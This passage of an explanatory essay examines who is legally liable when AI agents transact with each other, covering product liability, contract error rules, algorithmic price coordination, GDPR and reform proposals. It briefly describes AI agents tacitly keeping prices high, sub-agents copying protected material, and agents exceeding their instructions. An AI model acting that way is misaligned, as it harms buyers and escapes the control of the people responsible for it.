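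Suppose a patient's personal agent orders medicine from a pharmacy's agent. One agent records a daily dose, the other reads it as a dose for each meal, and the patient takes three times the intended amount. A court deciding whether an agent was defective can consider the agent's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it. A maker that expects its agent to exchange prescriptions with other agents would therefore find it hard to argue that it was not responsible for a misunderstanding about doses.

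If both agents were defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either maker, which could then try to recover a share from the other. If neither was defective, the patient would have no claim under the directive, even though the two agents caused the injury together.

The directive doesn't cover most business losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The furniture maker can't use it to recover the $6,000 spent on unwanted laptops, or the small mill to recover the profits lost when 20 agents overloaded its website. The directive also excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which could include hobbyists' agents.

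The directive usually doesn't apply to deployers either. The pharmacy didn't make its agent, so anyone bringing a claim against the pharmacy would have to rely on national law, typically by showing that the pharmacy was careless. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Deals that agents make

Contract law adapted to automated deals long before language models. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The federal E-SIGN Act also prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

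UETA's special rule for errors protects people but not their agents. Suppose the purchasing manager types 40 instead of 4 when ordering laptops from an automated shop that offers no way to correct the order. The manager can cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning the laptops unused. If the furniture maker's agent enters 40 by itself, no individual has made an error in dealing with the shop, so the rule doesn't apply.

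Two firms can prepare for that case by agreeing on a procedure for catching errors. If only one firm follows the procedure, and the other would have caught a mistake by following it too, the first firm can cancel the mistaken deal. For example, the furniture maker could send the seller a monthly purchase plan, and both could agree to check every order against it. If the furniture maker did its check but the seller's agent skipped its own and accepted an order for 40 laptops when the plan listed four, the furniture maker could cancel.

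Without such a procedure, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A US court may release a firm from a deal it made by mistake if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. A seller should doubt an order for 4,000 laptops from a firm with 40 employees, but it has little reason to doubt an order for 40. A signed spending limit that the seller could see would also help the buyer, because the seller would have trouble explaining why it accepted an order above the limit.

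In the confused coffee order, however, if neither firm had reason to know whether the other meant 18 bags or 18 crates, a court may find that they never reached an agreement, so there is no contract to enforce.

A Singapore case shows how judges have handled trades between two programs. In 2017, after a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, software belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020 that this broke its contract with B2C2. The buyers couldn't rely on the legal doctrine of mistake, because the court considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew, and that person hadn't set out to exploit a mistake.

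That approach suits software that does what a programmer wrote. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its bargaining moves in advance. A court could instead look at what the deployer knew when it set the agent's task, but this would put a deployer that learned very little about its agent in a stronger position than one that had tested it thoroughly.

Contract law also does little to help people outside the deal. The joiner facing higher oak prices has no contract to rely on, and neither do the five furniture makers that found no oak to reserve.

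### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition law in the United States and the EU prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices, whatever technology they use. If two mills' AI agents exchange messages and settle on a minimum price, the main legal question is whether the mills are responsible. Under EU law, a company is responsible for what its employees do in its name, even if managers knew nothing. It is responsible for what an independent contractor does if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute to it, or if it could have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. A court could compare an AI agent to an employee or to a contractor. In either case, a firm that told its agent to maximise profit and never read its messages would have a weak defence.

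Most of the recent enforcement concerns competitors that use the same software. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed that its software would stop using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing.

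States have passed their own laws. New York bans software that coordinates rents among landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits anyone from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the prices that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent behaviour.

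These measures hardly apply to two mills whose separate agents read each other's public prices and learn that price cuts are unprofitable. The agents share no confidential data, and the mills haven't agreed on anything or coerced anyone. A court would also struggle to design a remedy. Ordering the mills to ignore each other's prices would forbid the comparison on which ordinary competition depends, while ordering them to charge less would require the court to set a price for oak and revise it whenever costs changed.

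Authorities can act indirectly by blocking a merger that would leave too few sellers, or by investigating whether a shared supplier passes information between competitors. Neither measure compensates buyers after two independent agents have kept the price of oak at $16 for a year.

### Personal data that passes between agents

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether a person or an agent sends the data. When an insurer's agent books a repair, it may send the customer's name and a description of the damage. If it sends the whole claim file, including a medical report, the insurer has disclosed more than the task requires. The repair firm needs its own legal basis for keeping the report, and receiving it from the insurer's agent does not provide one.

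If both firms are responsible for the same unlawful use of data, the customer can claim full compensation from either, without having to prove which agent made the decisive mistake. If the firms decide together why and how to use the data, they must also agree on who answers customers' requests.

Data protection law can already cover a company whose automated output another company uses to make a decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored loan applicants for banks. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily. The legal limits on such decisions therefore applied to SCHUFA as well. The budgeting company could be in the same position if the bank's agent largely accepted the budgeting agent's answer, even if the budgeting agent isn't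 high-risk under the AI Act.

The GDPR covers only personal data, which usually excludes a firm's budget and its suppliers' prices. It also exempts purely personal or household activity, which could include a consumer's agent running errands. The right to have data deleted is hard to use when five agents have passed the data along and the customer can name only one company.

### Rules written for automated agents

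Some of the clearest rules stop owners from blaming their agents. Since January 2026, Californian law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Idaho and Utah prohibit legal personhood for AI, so nobody there can sue an agent in place of its owner. These rules don't determine how to divide a loss between two owners.

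China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, makes contracts concluded by automated systems binding on the parties that use them. China's 2023 measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public, so they have little bearing on private dealings between two firms' agents. The UK has mostly left AI to existing laws and regulators. The United Nations adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary.

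AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Both commitments concern each company's own controls. An auditor could choose to examine how a company's agents treat outsiders, but neither commitment sets rules for dealings between two companies' agents.

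### Whether existing law is enough

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, concluded in *Smart legal contracts* (2021) that the courts could already deal with contracts that software carries out automatically under existing law, and could extend familiar principles case by case without a new statute. One advantage of this approach is that judges can respond to actual disputes, whereas a legislature has to predict them.

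Several cases support applying existing law to AI agents. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A US court let a claim proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the basis that it had acted as an employer's agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks that include the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. No court has decided that case, but California could bring it without a law specific to agents.

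However, the Law Commission was mainly considering software that follows fixed code. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI, it raised the possibility that nobody would be liable for some harms caused by autonomous systems.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), who also describe the three lawsuits, make the case for new mechanisms. They argue that agent protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. Courts can answer these questions, but only slowly and after the event. It may also be unclear who owns the gains from agents' work, such as a new table design that two firms' agents produce together.

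The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would build legal checks into each transaction. An independent registry would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. The agent would carry a digital legal instrument that sets out its authority and could include the legislation and court decisions that apply to each act. Software would check each order against the instrument before it went through, and the furniture maker could revoke the agent's authority.

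This would help when the facts are in doubt. The mill would know whom to sue, and both firms would have a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Insurers might also find it easier to price the risk. That matters to Blycha and colleagues, who fear that strict liability without such tools would discourage firms from using agents at all.

But their account of negligence makes existing law look more capable than they suggest. They argue that a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a firm that deploys one can't excuse itself by calling the agent's behaviour unpredictable. If courts accept this, an injured party can win without a registry, provided it can find the firm and prove what happened.

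Like other registration schemes, AULA would also be hard to apply to owners who don't register. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list empirical validation as an open question. They predict that broad economic instability is likely if states don't adopt legal controls of this kind fast enough, which is a very strong claim for an untested system. It would be difficult for software to judge whether a delay was "reasonable", and firms would disagree about which program should decide.

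In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) take a position between the two. They want to keep existing legal doctrines and human responsibility, but think courts need a better way to trace fault through a group of agents. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing about the copying, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

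One proposal is for courts to examine how the system worked. A court would look at what goal the agent pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat these as evidence of intent, foresight and care. It would then map how the people and agents influenced one another to divide the blame. Courts could do this without a registry or a new kind of legal person, but they would need logs, which owners on an open network may not have kept.

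Better evidence would help most where the law already has a rule but the injured party can't prove its case, as in many disputes over contracts, negligence and personal data. It would help less where no rule exists. For example, a registry and complete logs could show which sawmills' agents had raised the price of oak, but a court would have no rule to enforce if the mills had never agreed to raise it.
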